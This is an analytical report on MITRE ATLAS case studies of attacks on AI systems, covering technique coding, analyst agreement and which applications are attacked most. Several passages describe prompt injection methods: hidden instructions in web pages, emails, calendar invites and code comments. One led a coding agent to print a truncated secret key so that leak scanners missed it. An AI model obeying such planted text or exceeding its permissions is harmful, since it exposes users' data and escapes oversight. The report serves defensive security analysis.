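### Four demonstrations in ten days

The poisoned add-on was one of four cases in MITRE's OpenClaw investigation of February 2026. In another, O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels on the open internet, some without a password. He read the owners' keys for other services from the configuration files and had an agent run commands for him. In the third, the security firm DepthFirst built a link that took over an agent as soon as its owner clicked it. In the fourth, another security firm, HiddenLayer, planted instructions in a web page, and OpenClaw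 followed them when its user asked for a summary. The agent then kept fetching new instructions from HiddenLayer's server.

MITRE drew the four attacks as one graph, with techniques as points and the order of steps as connections, to see which techniques recur. Its report identifies prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the recurring ones "chokepoint techniques". Focusing on them is sensible because a defence against a shared step helps against several attacks at once.

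A count from the July 2026 data file, after MITRE's revisions, gives this picture:

| Demonstration | Steps | Prompt injection | Misuse of the agent's tools | Changed configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed control panels, 25 January | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poisoned add-on, 26 January | 12 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Malicious link, 1 February | 9 | No | No | Yes |
| Instructions in a web page, 3 February | 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

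None of the three techniques occurs in all four attacks, so "chokepoint" overstates the result. The important exception is the malicious link, which ran a script in the victim's browser. The script stole the token that gives access to the agent and used it to switch off the requests for permission. It did not need to manipulate the language model, so even a perfect prompt injection filter would not have stopped it. The ranking also rests on only four attacks, so one more could change it.

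MITRE reports seven new techniques that it calls "unique" to OpenClaw. It probably means new to ATLAS, because it adds that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere. Its table mixes new techniques with some that had been in ATLAS since September 2025, such as modifying an agent's configuration. For three techniques, including that one, the table lists mitigations as "Still Under Investigation".

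Both Sundar and MITRE's report call the four cases incidents. The data file classes them as exercises, which is correct because researchers carried out all four and no malicious attacker was involved. ATLAS has 18 incidents, so reclassifying these four as incidents would inflate the count by more than a fifth.

The cases are still better evidence than many laboratory tests, because the exposed control panels and the 16 computers that contacted O'Reilly's server belonged to real people. The cases prove that the weaknesses existed outside the laboratory in early 2026, but they can't show how often criminals exploited them. Nor can they show whether criminals would choose the same methods, since a researcher who wants to warn the public looks for an attack that is easy to explain and harmless to carry out.

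### What a maturity grade measures

In September 2025 MITRE began grading each technique in ATLAS as feasible in research, demonstrated on a realistic system, or realized by a real attacker. The grade reflects the best evidence available, and one case is enough to raise it.

A technique's maturity grade is a weak proxy for its real-world likelihood, although MITRE's OpenClaw report treats it as one. A technique that one criminal used once has the same grade as one that criminals use every day, and a technique whose victims never notice it may stay at "demonstrated" for years.

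Grades also depend on how broadly MITRE defines the technique. MITRE grades acquiring public AI artifacts, such as models and datasets, as "realized", but grades the narrower variant, acquiring datasets, as only "demonstrated". A tester who looks up the broad technique could therefore conclude that criminals have acquired datasets, when only exercises are on record.

The most common mistake is likely to be applying one technique's grade to a whole scenario. In the freight company's case, the agent emails customer records to an outsider. MITRE grades the technique behind that step, exfiltration through an agent's tools, as realized, and the Postmark add-on is a real example of it. But the Postmark attacker had altered the tool itself, while the freight scenario depends on an instruction hidden in an incoming email, for which ATLAS has demonstrations but no incident. The scenario as a whole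 is therefore not realized, even though its last step is.

Even a scenario made up entirely of realized techniques may never have happened, because each technique may come from a different attack on a different product. If an attack has four independent steps that each work half the time, the whole attack succeeds in about 6 per cent of attempts (0.5⁴). Maturity grades don't include these probabilities, so nobody can use them to calculate a scenario's chance of success.

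A scenario therefore needs its own grade, based on whether anyone has carried out the entire sequence, whether the attacker was malicious, and how closely the target resembled the system under test. By that standard, the poisoned add-on is a demonstrated scenario that involved real users, but its final stage is hypothetical.

### Steps that nobody reported

Analysts like complete stories, and in this format an attack that stops halfway looks unfinished next to the others. In the entry on the exposed control panels, the last three of the ten steps describe what O'Reilly could have done: manipulate the chat history, steal private conversations and impersonate the user. The wording makes this clear, but the file stores these steps in the same way as the seven he carried out, so a program that counts techniques would count all ten.

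The Amazon Q entry has a more serious fault. According to its summary, the planted instruction failed to run because of a syntax error and affected no customers, but the entry's last step describes the agent deleting files and cloud resources. MITRE's OpenClaw report, published ten days after this entry, grades such deletion through an agent's tools as demonstrated, not realized. If nothing was deleted, that grade is right and the entry's last step is wrong.

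The entry on the Skynet malware shows a better way to handle a failed attack. Skynet contained a message telling AI malware detectors to ignore it. A note beside that step records that the message didn't work on any of the models the security firm Check Point tested, and a second note records that the stolen files never left the machine. A field for the outcome of each step, with values such as "succeeded", "failed" and "hypothetical", would give a program the same information.

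Some errors in a library entry come from the report it is based on. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), a study of how specific the recorded behaviour of hacking groups is, examined a 2022 report on a group called Lyceum. The report ended with a table of eight techniques, and ATT&CK attributed exactly those eight to Lyceum based on that report. The contributor had probably copied the table. Copying saves time, but any mistake in the table then enters the library, where it looks like the result of independent analysis.

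### When analysts disagree

The best recent evidence on disagreement between analysts concerns ATT&CK, not ATLAS. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,076 sentences from 83 reports on real intrusions. Two analysts labelled each sentence with every technique that applied, from a list of 211, or with none. The task is hard because 40 per cent of the 1,281 sentences that described a technique described two or more.

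The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two analysts each find phishing in 10 of 100 sentences. They would agree on 82 per cent of the sentences by chance, mostly because both would usually answer no. If they actually agree on 94 per cent, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, which means they achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement over chance.

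Ryan and colleagues reached an average kappa of 0.68 only after the analysts had gone back over 981 sentences on which agreement was low. Agreement didn't exceed the researchers' own threshold of 0.7 for 49 of the 114 techniques that occurred. The figures for rare techniques are also shaky, because the researchers checked agreement on samples of 195 and then 98 sentences, and 27 of the techniques occurred only once in the collection.

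ATLAS has similar inconsistencies. It classifies an agent running a command through its own tool as Privilege Escalation in the poisoned add-on case, but as Execution in HiddenLayer's attack on the same product, from the same month's investigation. Either label is defensible, since the attacker gains both the agent's permissions and the ability to run commands. But a count of cases by tactic would then partly measure the analysts' labelling habits.

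At least one classification looks like a plain error. O'Reilly typed his commands straight into the control panels he had found, and the entry describes him as prompting the agent directly, yet it lists the step as an indirect prompt injection. A tester who filtered the library for indirect injections would therefore get a case that contains none.

Double coding is the usual remedy. Ryan and colleagues had the analysts label their reports separately, compared a sample, relabelled the doubtful sentences, checked again and settled the remaining conflicts in a meeting. They also kept the 795 sentences that matched no technique, so that people and programs could learn when to leave a sentence unlabelled. The procedure is slow, so maintainers who want to publish an entry within days of an attack may have to postpone double coding until a later revision.

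Other remedies concern the evidence behind each choice. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe the 2026 version of Attack Flow, a MITRE tool that helps defenders connect the evidence from an incident into a sequence and add the context they need to act on it. The centre, which ran the project Cunningham and Dotter describe, has also worked on ambiguous techniques, with minimum requirements for the recorded data and a score for the analyst's confidence. ATLAS case studies would benefit from such a score, because a guess about why a user clicked "yes" currently looks as certain as a line in a server log.

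### Behaviour without a technique

Sometimes an analyst understands what the attacker did but finds no existing technique that matches it. The analyst can then choose the closest one, use a broader heading or propose a new technique. Choosing the closest match keeps the entry complete but hides what was new about the attack. A broader heading is safer but less informative.

New techniques solve the problem for later cases. In September 2025 MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques for AI agents, including poisoning an agent's memory and stealing passwords from its configuration. It also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", a name that covers far more than plugins. Cunningham and Dotter report that the project they describe produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

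Each technique added to the list makes the older entries slightly out of date. Unless somebody recodes them, a search for memory poisoning will miss attacks from before that technique was added, and the technique will seem to have first appeared then. The modification date shows that MITRE has changed an entry, but not how. Anyone who studies trends should therefore recode all the cases with a single version of the list, or at least note which version applied to each.

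### Can software code the reports?

Coding by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, assembled 93 threats to machine-learning systems: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from academic literature. Several cooperating AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched more than 300 scientific articles for attack techniques, weaknesses and the stage of a model's life at which each attack occurs. The system retrieved relevant passages before answering so that its answers would rest on evidence in the articles. The researchers then connected the results in a graph with known flaws from 854 software repositories.

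The paper reports several threats that ATLAS lacked, such as stealing commercial language models through their public interfaces and recovering training data that a model has memorised. Automation is sensible here because no analyst can read everything. But 55 of the 93 threats (59 per cent) come from academic literature, so the collection reflects what researchers have thought of more than what attackers do. The paper also describes the 26 ATLAS cases as "real-world incidents", although most ATLAS cases are exercises.

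Some of the coding is also doubtful. The paper lists convolutional neural networks, which are used mainly for images, among the most targeted models and gives GPT-2 as an example. GPT-2 is a language model with a different design, the transformer. A table of the most attacked types of model would repeat this mistake, whether a person or a program made it. MITRE also fills gaps in ATLAS quickly. In March 2026 it added Anthropic's accusation that three laboratories had copied Claude through its public interface.

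Several groups have measured how well language models map reports to ATT&CK. They use two numbers. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the model finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1, and a model can't get a good score by listing every technique or by naming only the most obvious one.

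Ryan and colleagues tested seven open models on their sentences, and the best, DeepSeek-V2.5, reached an F1 of 0.22. Larger models did better, while examples in the prompt and instructions to reason step by step made no significant difference. The models were given the full list of 211 techniques, so the task didn't depend on recalling their names. But they ran in compressed form, and DeepSeek-V2.5 dates from 2024, so 0.22 is a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do.

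*A SoK for SoCs* (2026) reports a much higher score, an F1 of 0.71, for three models given 45 sandbox reports, which are automatic records of what a suspicious program did on an isolated computer. The two scores aren't comparable, because a complete record of a program's behaviour gives a model more information than a sentence of prose does. Accounts of attacks on AI, like O'Reilly's post, are mostly prose.

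The errors in the sandbox test are more worrying than the score. All three models missed masquerading, in which an attacker disguises something malicious as something legitimate, although it occurred in 21 of the reports. The poisoned add-on, with its lookalike web address, uses this kind of disguise. For ten techniques, every model missed real examples and also flagged the technique in reports that didn't contain it, so taking a majority vote among several models would not remove such errors.

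*Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) used models to turn threat reports into emulation plans. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the models tested, about 95 per cent of the planned actions had a technique number that exists in ATT&CK. On average, about 74 per cent of the techniques in a plan also appeared in the report, and the plan covered about 52 per cent of the report's techniques, which gives an F1 of about 0.61. Coverage was low partly because the count missed some techniques that had been absorbed into other steps with the same effect. Even so, a plan that leaves out nearly half of the report's techniques could give a tester false confidence.

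The older problem is that models invent techniques. In *Kitten or Panda?*, GPT-4 read the Lyceum report without its table and returned 11 technique numbers, while the table had listed 8. Across the reports, it often named techniques that weren't in them. By 2026, nearly all the technique numbers in the emulation plans were real, but a real number can still be the wrong one, and that error is harder to notice than a number that doesn't exist.

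All four measurements concern ATT&CK, and results for ATLAS could be better or worse. ATLAS has fewer techniques, which should make the task easier. But its techniques are newer and change every month, so a model may have learned an outdated list. For now, a language model can reasonably suggest techniques and cite the sentence that supports each, if an analyst checks the suggestions against the report and also reads the passages for which the model suggested nothing.

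## Which AI applications are exploited most often in reported attacks?

The most common targets in ATLAS are public chatbots and AI agents with tools, including coding assistants, with 13 of the 68 case studies each. But 23 of those 26 cases are demonstrations. Of the 18 cases that MITRE classes as incidents, the largest group is the six attacks on AI servers, model hubs and add-on registries. Four others targeted face recognition, and only three targeted chatbots, workplace assistants or agents.

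MITRE doesn't sort its case studies by application, so the classification below is our own. It covers every case study in the July 2026 file. The last column lists the case numbers (23 means AML.CS0023) so that readers who disagree with how we classified a case can recount.

| Application family | Incidents | Demonstrations | Total | Case numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants and other agents with tools | 1 | 12 | 13 | 41, 45–52, 54, 55, 62, 67 |
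| Public chatbots | 2 | 11 | 13 | 9, 16, 20–22, 29, 36, 38, 40, 56, 60, 63, 66 |
| AI servers, model hubs and add-on registries | 6 | 6 | 12 | 15, 18, 19, 23, 27, 28, 30, 31, 53, 57, 64, 65 |
| Filters and detectors for spam, malware and fraud | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0–3, 8, 14, 32, 43 |
| Face recognition and identity checks | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4, 6, 12, 17, 33, 34 |
| Workplace assistants that read mail and documents | 0 | 6 | 6 | 24, 26, 35, 37, 39, 59 |
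| Vehicles and sensors | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Other AI systems | 0 | 7 | 7 | 5, 7, 10, 11, 13, 25, 58 |
| AI only as a tool or relay | 2 | 1 | 3 | 42, 44, 61 |
| Total | 18 | 50 | 68 | |

### Coding rules

The classification uses each entry's summary, target, type and date, but not its list of steps. The rules are:

- Each case counts once, under the system that MITRE names as the target. If MITRE names only an organisation, the summary decides. The target of the Californian benefit fraud, for example, is a government department, but the fraudster deceived an identity check.
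- MITRE's own label decides whether a case is an incident or a demonstration.
- ChatGPT, Gemini and similar services count as public chatbots even if the attacker reached them through an email or a shared document. Products sold mainly to organisations, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack AI, count as workplace assistants.
- AI servers include cloud services that rent out models, and the general software and notebooks with which developers build them. Software for building agents counts with agents.
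- A poisoned add-on counts under agents if MITRE names the agent as the target, as with OpenClaw, and under registries if MITRE names the add-on itself, as with Postmark.
- Cases in which AI was only a tool or a relay have their own row. They are the LAMEHUG malware, a program called SesameOp that received its commands through OpenAI's programming interface, and a demonstration of the same trick with Grok and Microsoft Copilot.

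A second coder would classify some entries differently. Four of the 13 chatbot cases involve a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation. Counting them under workplace assistants would leave 9 chatbot cases and 10 workplace assistant cases, and agents would rank first alone. If Postmark were counted under agents, they would have 14 cases and a second incident.

The contrast between incidents and demonstrations doesn't depend on these choices. Demonstrations make up 29 of the 32 cases involving chatbots, workplace assistants and agents, while 13 of the 26 cases involving servers, detectors and face recognition are incidents.

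MITRE classes the exposure of Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to the police, as an incident, but it is closer to a demonstration. The only people known to have got in were researchers at the security firm spiderSilk, who found in 2020 that anybody could register for an account on Clearview's private code repository. Without this case, face recognition would have three incidents, the same number as the detectors.

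### Servers, model hubs and add-ons

The attacks on Ray servers, which began in September 2023, are the largest case by estimated value. Ray does not check who sends it a job. Its maker, Anyscale, calls this a design decision, because it expects customers to keep Ray on a protected network, but many left it open to the internet. Oligo, the security firm that discovered the attacks, estimated the value of the compromised machines, not the measured loss, at nearly $1 billion.

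Attackers were still using the same flaw two years later. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign that Oligo found in early November 2025, in which attackers turned Ray servers into a self-spreading botnet, or network of hijacked machines. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* quotes Oligo's figure of more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when the firm discovered the first campaign. Attackers could reach these servers, but nobody has shown how many they took over. ATLAS has only one entry for Ray, so the second campaign doesn't add to the count.

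In two other incidents, criminals wanted free use of somebody else's model. In May 2024 the security firm Sysdig reported that attackers with stolen cloud passwords had checked which language models their victims could use and set up a service for reselling access. Sysdig estimated that this could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day for a single model. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected Microsoft customers' keys that had leaked onto public websites, then sold tools for bypassing the safeguards on the Azure OpenAI Service. Buyers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things, and Microsoft sued the group.

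The remaining three incidents in this family involved poisoned files. One was the Postmark add-on, which copied users' emails to its author. In December 2022, someone published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a toolkit for building models. For five days, people who installed the test version of PyTorch on Linux could get this package instead of the real component, and it exposed sensitive information on their machines. In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs reported models on Hugging Face that gave an attacker control of any computer that loaded them. The files appeared to be damaged on purpose, so that the malicious part ran before the file failed to load. Hugging Face's scanner, designed for complete files, didn't flag them.

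These attackers didn't need to know much about machine learning. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents in AI agents, argues that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and poisoned software to sophisticated attacks tailored to a model, because the conventional methods are cheaper and more reliable. The ATLAS incidents partly support this. Excluding two in which AI was only a tool, 8 of the remaining 16 began with stolen or badly managed access, an unprotected system or a malicious file. In the other 8, someone deceived a model, fed it bad data, tried to do either, or copied its abilities by querying it.

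### Face recognition and detectors

The fraud against Shanghai's tax office is the best example of an attack that deceived a model and made money. Two people bought identity details and high-definition face photographs on an online black market and used the identities to register accounts in the tax system. They then bought cheap customised phones and installed a virtual camera, an app that feeds the phone a prepared video instead of live footage. Another program turned the photographs into videos with realistic movements such as blinking, and the face check accepted them. The pair set up a shell company, sent invoices through the tax system to supposed clients, and collected $77 million. MITRE dates the case to 2020, but the scheme began in 2018.

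The man who defrauded California used much simpler equipment. He put photographs of himself in wigs on fake driving licences in other people's names, then wore the matching wig for the selfie that ID.me, the identity-checking company, compared with the licence. He filed at least 180 false claims between October 2020 and December 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. A more accurate face-matching model wouldn't have helped, because both pictures did show the same man and the weak point was the check on the licence.

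The fourth incident in this family, the ProKYC kit for faking selfie videos, is weaker evidence. A security firm found criminals selling the kit, and MITRE's entry describes how a buyer could use it. This shows that there is a market for such attacks, but not how many succeed.

Among the incidents involving detectors, the most informative comes from the logs of a commercial system that blocks phishing sites, which imitate well-known companies to collect passwords. In December 2022, Norton's researchers found sites whose owners had altered the companies' logos by hand. The changes deceived the model that looks for copied brands, but the system's other models, which looked for different things, still flagged the sites, so the attack caused no recorded damage.

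The demonstrations against detectors are far more elaborate. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, collected about 60 million records of web traffic and trained their own copy of a malware detector to practise on. Another team discovered that Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in email headers. The team sent many emails through the filter, trained a copy on the scores and used it to write malicious emails that the real filter rated as safe. Both methods work, but a tester who used only these would miss the manual logo changes that real attackers tried.

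The other two detector incidents are the Skynet malware and a 2020 case involving VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files. Skynet contained a message to AI detectors, which had no effect. In the 2020 case, somebody flooded VirusTotal with altered copies of one piece of ransomware. Many of the copies couldn't run, but several security vendors still began to classify them as that ransomware, so the flood had corrupted the data their models learn from.

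### Chatbots, workplace assistants and agents

The two chatbot incidents are the poisoning of Microsoft's Tay in March 2016 and the copying of Claude in 2026. Users of the message board 4chan exploited Tay's "repeat after me" command, which made the chatbot say anything they typed. The only source for the Claude incident is Anthropic, the alleged victim and a competitor of the accused laboratories.

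Few products now learn directly from conversations as Tay did, so a demonstration from August 2025 is a better guide to current chatbots. Researchers at the news site Cybernews asked Lenovo's support chatbot, Lena, for product information and told it to include malicious web code in the formatting of its answer. The chatbot saved its reply in the chat history. The researchers then asked for a human. When the support worker opened the transcript, the code ran in the worker's browser and sent out the cookie that kept the worker logged in. An attacker with a valid cookie could have entered the support system and read other customers' conversations. Lenovo says it has taken corrective action.

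ATLAS lists only demonstrations for workplace assistants. One of them, EchoLeak, from May 2025, is well documented because Aim Security found it in a product that companies were using. Its researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot. When Copilot retrieved the email as background for an answer, it searched the files and messages that the user could see and put sensitive details into requests to a web address that the researchers controlled. The attack got past a prompt injection filter, a feature that removes links, and a rule about which websites the page may contact. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, and there is no recorded damage.

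By the earlier formula for expected reports, poor detection alone could explain why this family has no incidents.

The only incident involving an agent, the attack on Amazon Q, failed only because of a syntax error. On 13 July 2025 the attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add a destructive instruction to the coding assistant's source code. The code was meant to start the assistant with permission to use all its tools and without stopping to ask the user anything. The instruction passed Amazon's checks, and the company released the altered version on 17 July. Amazon acknowledged the problem on 23 July and had withdrawn the release by 25 July.

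In 2026, Microsoft researchers demonstrated another way to attack a coding assistant. They tested a version of Claude Code that works automatically on projects stored on GitHub, the code-sharing site. They wrote a comment that looked like a compliance review and contained instructions for the agent. The agent followed them, read a secret key from its own settings and printed it without the first few characters, so neither Claude's refusal behaviour nor GitHub's search for leaked passwords caught it. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May.

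The attacker in that scenario only needs to be able to post a comment, which anyone may do on a public project. This makes the method easy to adapt to other coding agents, although the researchers ran it only in their own laboratory.

### Vehicles and other missing targets

ATLAS has no case study of an attack on a vehicle, a drone or an industrial sensor. The closest example is SafeBreach's demonstration against Google's Gemini in August 2025. The researchers put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events, and a harmless reply from the user, such as "Thanks", later triggered the instructions. They could make Gemini operate the windows, boiler and lights of a connected home. The case counts as an attack on a chatbot because the equipment correctly carried out Gemini's commands.

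Vehicle makers can't conclude from this that nobody attacks their cars, because a misread road sign may look like an ordinary error. ATLAS also depends on what people submit, and security firms that sell protection for office software have little reason to study cars.

The seven cases under "other AI systems" are all demonstrations, and each involves a different kind of product. They include the copied translation services, a replica of OpenAI's GPT-2, and 54 Android apps into which researchers could have inserted hidden behaviour. In the most recently added case, the security firm Skyld extracted image-editing models that Google Photos had stored on users' phones. Some of the models were encrypted on disk, but the phone has to decrypt a model before using it, and Skyld copied them at that point.

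### From malware detectors to agents

The most common target has changed twice:

| Application family | To 2022 | 2023–2024 | 2025–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants and other agents with tools | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Public chatbots | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| AI servers, model hubs and add-on registries | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Filters and detectors | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Face recognition and identity checks | 4 | 2 | 0 |
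| Workplace assistants | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Other AI systems | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| AI only as a tool or relay | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 20 | 29 |

Filters and detectors were exploited most often until 2022, chatbots in 2023 and 2024, and agents since 2025. Four of the twelve recent agent cases are the OpenClaw demonstrations, all from the same ten days, but agents would still rank first without them. The dates are approximate because MITRE gives some cases the date of the attack and others the date of a publication. For example, it dates a study of 11 toolkits for building language-model applications to February 2025, although the researchers first posted the paper in September 2023.

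The incidents alone show a different pattern. Three of the seven incidents up to 2022 concerned face recognition. In 2023 and 2024, three of the four concerned servers and rented models. Of the seven since then, two concerned hubs and registries, two concerned AI as a tool, and one each concerned agents, chatbots and detectors. The sudden rise in attacks on agents is therefore a rise in demonstrations. With so few incidents, a single new report could change which family leads in any period.

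Some of the change must come from new products, since nobody could attack coding agents before companies sold them. But researchers also moved on to new subjects. Palo Alto Networks supplied two demonstrations against its own malware detectors in 2020, and in 2025 its researchers attacked Hugging Face by registering the abandoned account names of model developers. Programs that still fetched a model under the old name then received the researchers' malicious replacement. Malware authors presumably remained interested in evading detectors after 2022, but evading one is no longer news.

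A few researchers can also strongly affect the totals. One researcher, who writes Embrace the Red, is responsible for 4 of the 11 chatbot demonstrations. Security firms also benefit from the publicity that case studies bring. Trend Micro promoted its case study, on unprotected stores of software that contained more than 1,000 AI models, as "both rare and highly impactful" because ATLAS had accepted only 31 cases since 2020. If a firm that specialised in face recognition submitted as many cases as Embrace the Red, the face recognition family would rise from six cases to eleven.

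Older counts need correcting for this shift. The collection by Foundjem and colleagues includes ATLAS cases only up to 2024, so it misses 12 of the 13 agent cases. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a similar count of 89 attack scenarios, in which convolutional neural networks are also among the most attacked models. That result is plausible for a period when detectors and face checks were the most common targets, but it does little to help a company choose tests for a coding agent.

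### How other sources count

The closest independent comparison is *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and attacks involving AI agents. It separates cases where AI was the target from cases where an agent did the damage, and marks demonstrations by researchers. One entry describes a demonstration in which an attacker's code ran on 16 people's machines without their consent. This is almost certainly O'Reilly's poisoned OpenClaw add-on, which 16 people installed and ran. The registry lists it under "Agent acted", whereas the count above treats OpenClaw as the target.

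Both choices are reasonable, because the add-on attacked the agent and the agent then ran the code. But anyone who compared only the registry's "AI as target" entries with ATLAS would think the case was missing from the registry. The registry also covers only agents, so it can't show whether they are attacked more often than face recognition. Its entries differ greatly in size. Another demonstration found 11,908 working passwords and keys, but it counts as one entry, as does the one involving 16 machines.

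A much larger collection is sorted by type of weakness. OWASP, a non-profit, publishes a top ten of risks for applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared practitioners' ranking of those risks with 6,639 classified records. Both help lead the OWASP project, but they present the analysis as their own work, not an official release. They found weak agreement, with a kappa of about 0.20 and a 90 per cent interval that includes zero, so the true agreement could be no better than chance.

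The collection is almost a hundred times the size of ATLAS because, unlike ATLAS, it draws mainly on public lists of software flaws, which supply about 95 per cent of its classified records. The rest come from a database of AI controversies. Many of the flaws may never have harmed anyone. An open-source toolkit with twenty repaired faults would add up to twenty records. The Shanghai fraud did not depend on a listed flaw, so it could enter only through the much smaller database of controversies. A ranking based on these records therefore over-represents software whose makers publish their repairs.

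The sorting is also uncertain. Three language models classified the records by vote, and Lambros and Wilson had people check samples. In two categories, 93 per cent of the checked labels were right. For weaknesses in the databases that language models search, only 13 per cent were. Analysts can correct a count for such errors:

estimated true number = labelled records × precision / recall

Suppose the models put 100 records in that category. At a precision of 13 per cent, only 13 belong there. If the models find half of the real cases, which is a recall of 0.5, the estimate is 26. Low precision by itself lowers the estimate and only low recall raises it, although Lambros and Wilson say that low precision leads to large upward corrections. They couldn't estimate recall for three risks, including data and model poisoning, and the places of those three in the final list are based only on the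 votes of about 29 practitioners.

The ranking in ATLAS also depends on what counts as one attack, and agents' add-ons are the clearest example. *SkillSieve* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious add-ons, cites an audit of 2,857 add-ons that found 341 (12 per cent) were malicious. A single campaign, ClawHavoc, was responsible for 335 of these. Counting each malicious file would add 335 attacks to the registries' total, but ATLAS would probably record the whole campaign as one case study. Its July file has no case study on ClawHavoc.

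The share of malicious add-ons is just as sensitive to one campaign. In the smaller audit, it falls from 12 per cent to 0.24 per cent (6 of 2,522) without ClawHavoc's files. That is close to the 0.16 per cent found in a larger study, cited in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026), which tested the behaviour of 98,380 add-ons and confirmed 157 as malicious. The two studies used different collections and methods, so the match may be partly luck, but the campaign accounts for most of the gap between 12 and 0.16 per cent.

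*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) takes the opposite approach and lists only seven incidents. It includes an event only if the discoverer published a technical account and the root cause differs from those already on the list, so repeats of the same attack count once. This works well for collecting methods to test, but the total doesn't measure how often attackers use them. The list of "real-world incidents" also includes demonstrations. In one from December 2025, researchers at Cato Networks hid the MedusaLocker ransomware in an add-on's script. The agent ran the script without reading its code, and the ransomware encrypted the user's files.

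These collections neither confirm nor refute the order of the families in ATLAS, because none sorts attacks across all applications. They do support the more general finding about language models: *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes extensive academic literature on the security of AI and AI agents but relatively few documented incidents in real use.

### Documented methods and risk per deployment

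The ranking is a good guide to where testers can find worked examples. A team testing a coding agent can choose from 13 cases, including ones where instructions were hidden in a web page, a project comment or a configuration file. A team testing a face check has fewer cases, but two of them show in detail how criminals stole millions. A team testing a vehicle's cameras has to look outside ATLAS, where the empty row for that application reflects a gap in the collection.

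The ranking doesn't show which application is most likely to be attacked, because the totals aren't adjusted for how many organisations use each one. Some usage data exist for agents' add-ons. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports a study of 177,436 tools available to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Software development tools made up 67 per cent of the total and 90 per cent of server downloads, so a high number of attacks on them would be unsurprising even if each tool were fairly safe.

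If coding tools, with 90 per cent of the downloads, suffered a hypothetical 80 of every 100 attacks on such add-ons, they would have four times as many attacks as all the others together but less than half the risk per download. They would have 80/90, or about 0.9, attacks for each percentage point of downloads, compared with 20/10, or 2, for the others. Downloads are a poor measure of use, however, since one company may download a tool a thousand times and another may run a single copy all year.

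The same study found that tools able to change something outside the agent, for example by sending a message or editing a file, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of the total between November 2024 and February 2026. An attacker who takes over an agent with such tools can do more harm than one who takes over an agent that only reads. The risk for each deployment can therefore rise even if the number of attacks stays the same, and a count of case studies would not show this increase.

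## How are the attackers profiled?

The same chatbot may face a bored teenager, a fraudster and a foreign intelligence service, and a test designed for one reveals little about the others. Testers use threat actor profiles to decide whom to imitate. The actor field in ATLAS holds only a name, so profile writers take their categories mostly from schemes designed for conventional computer security.

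### What a profile contains

The motive is what the attacker hopes to gain. The chip maker Intel at first left it out of its catalogue of attackers, because its security staff thought they needed the same defences against someone seeking fame as against someone seeking money. *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (Casey, 2015) explains why they changed their minds. Organised criminals generally take only what they can easily turn into cash, while people who want notoriety ignore targets that nobody will notice. A spy may work quietly for years, but a vandal soon loses interest. Casey also separates an organisation's motive, which determines the target, from those of its members. A member's own motive is often just a pay cheque, but it strongly influences what that person does there.

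Skill is what the attacker can do, and resources are the time, money, people and computing power the attacker has. An attacker may have one without the other. A skilled student may have only a laptop, and a wealthy criminal gang may have to buy all its tools.

Access is what the attacker can send, read or change. The freight company's attacker can only send an email, whereas the person who attacked Amazon Q had a token that allowed them to change the product's source code. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the model and the system around it, and it can differ greatly between outsiders with the same access. Anyone could send mail through Proofpoint's filter, but only the researchers who noticed its scores in the email headers could use those scores to train a copy of the model.

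The last attribute, tolerance of being caught, affects how often the attacker can try, and therefore how much risk a given test result implies. In the earlier hospital appointment assistant example, the malicious email succeeded in 12 per cent of trials. An attacker who will risk only one email has a 12 per cent chance of success, while one who doesn't mind being noticed and sends twenty has about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.88²⁰) of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent and nobody blocks the sender.

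### Four schemes compared

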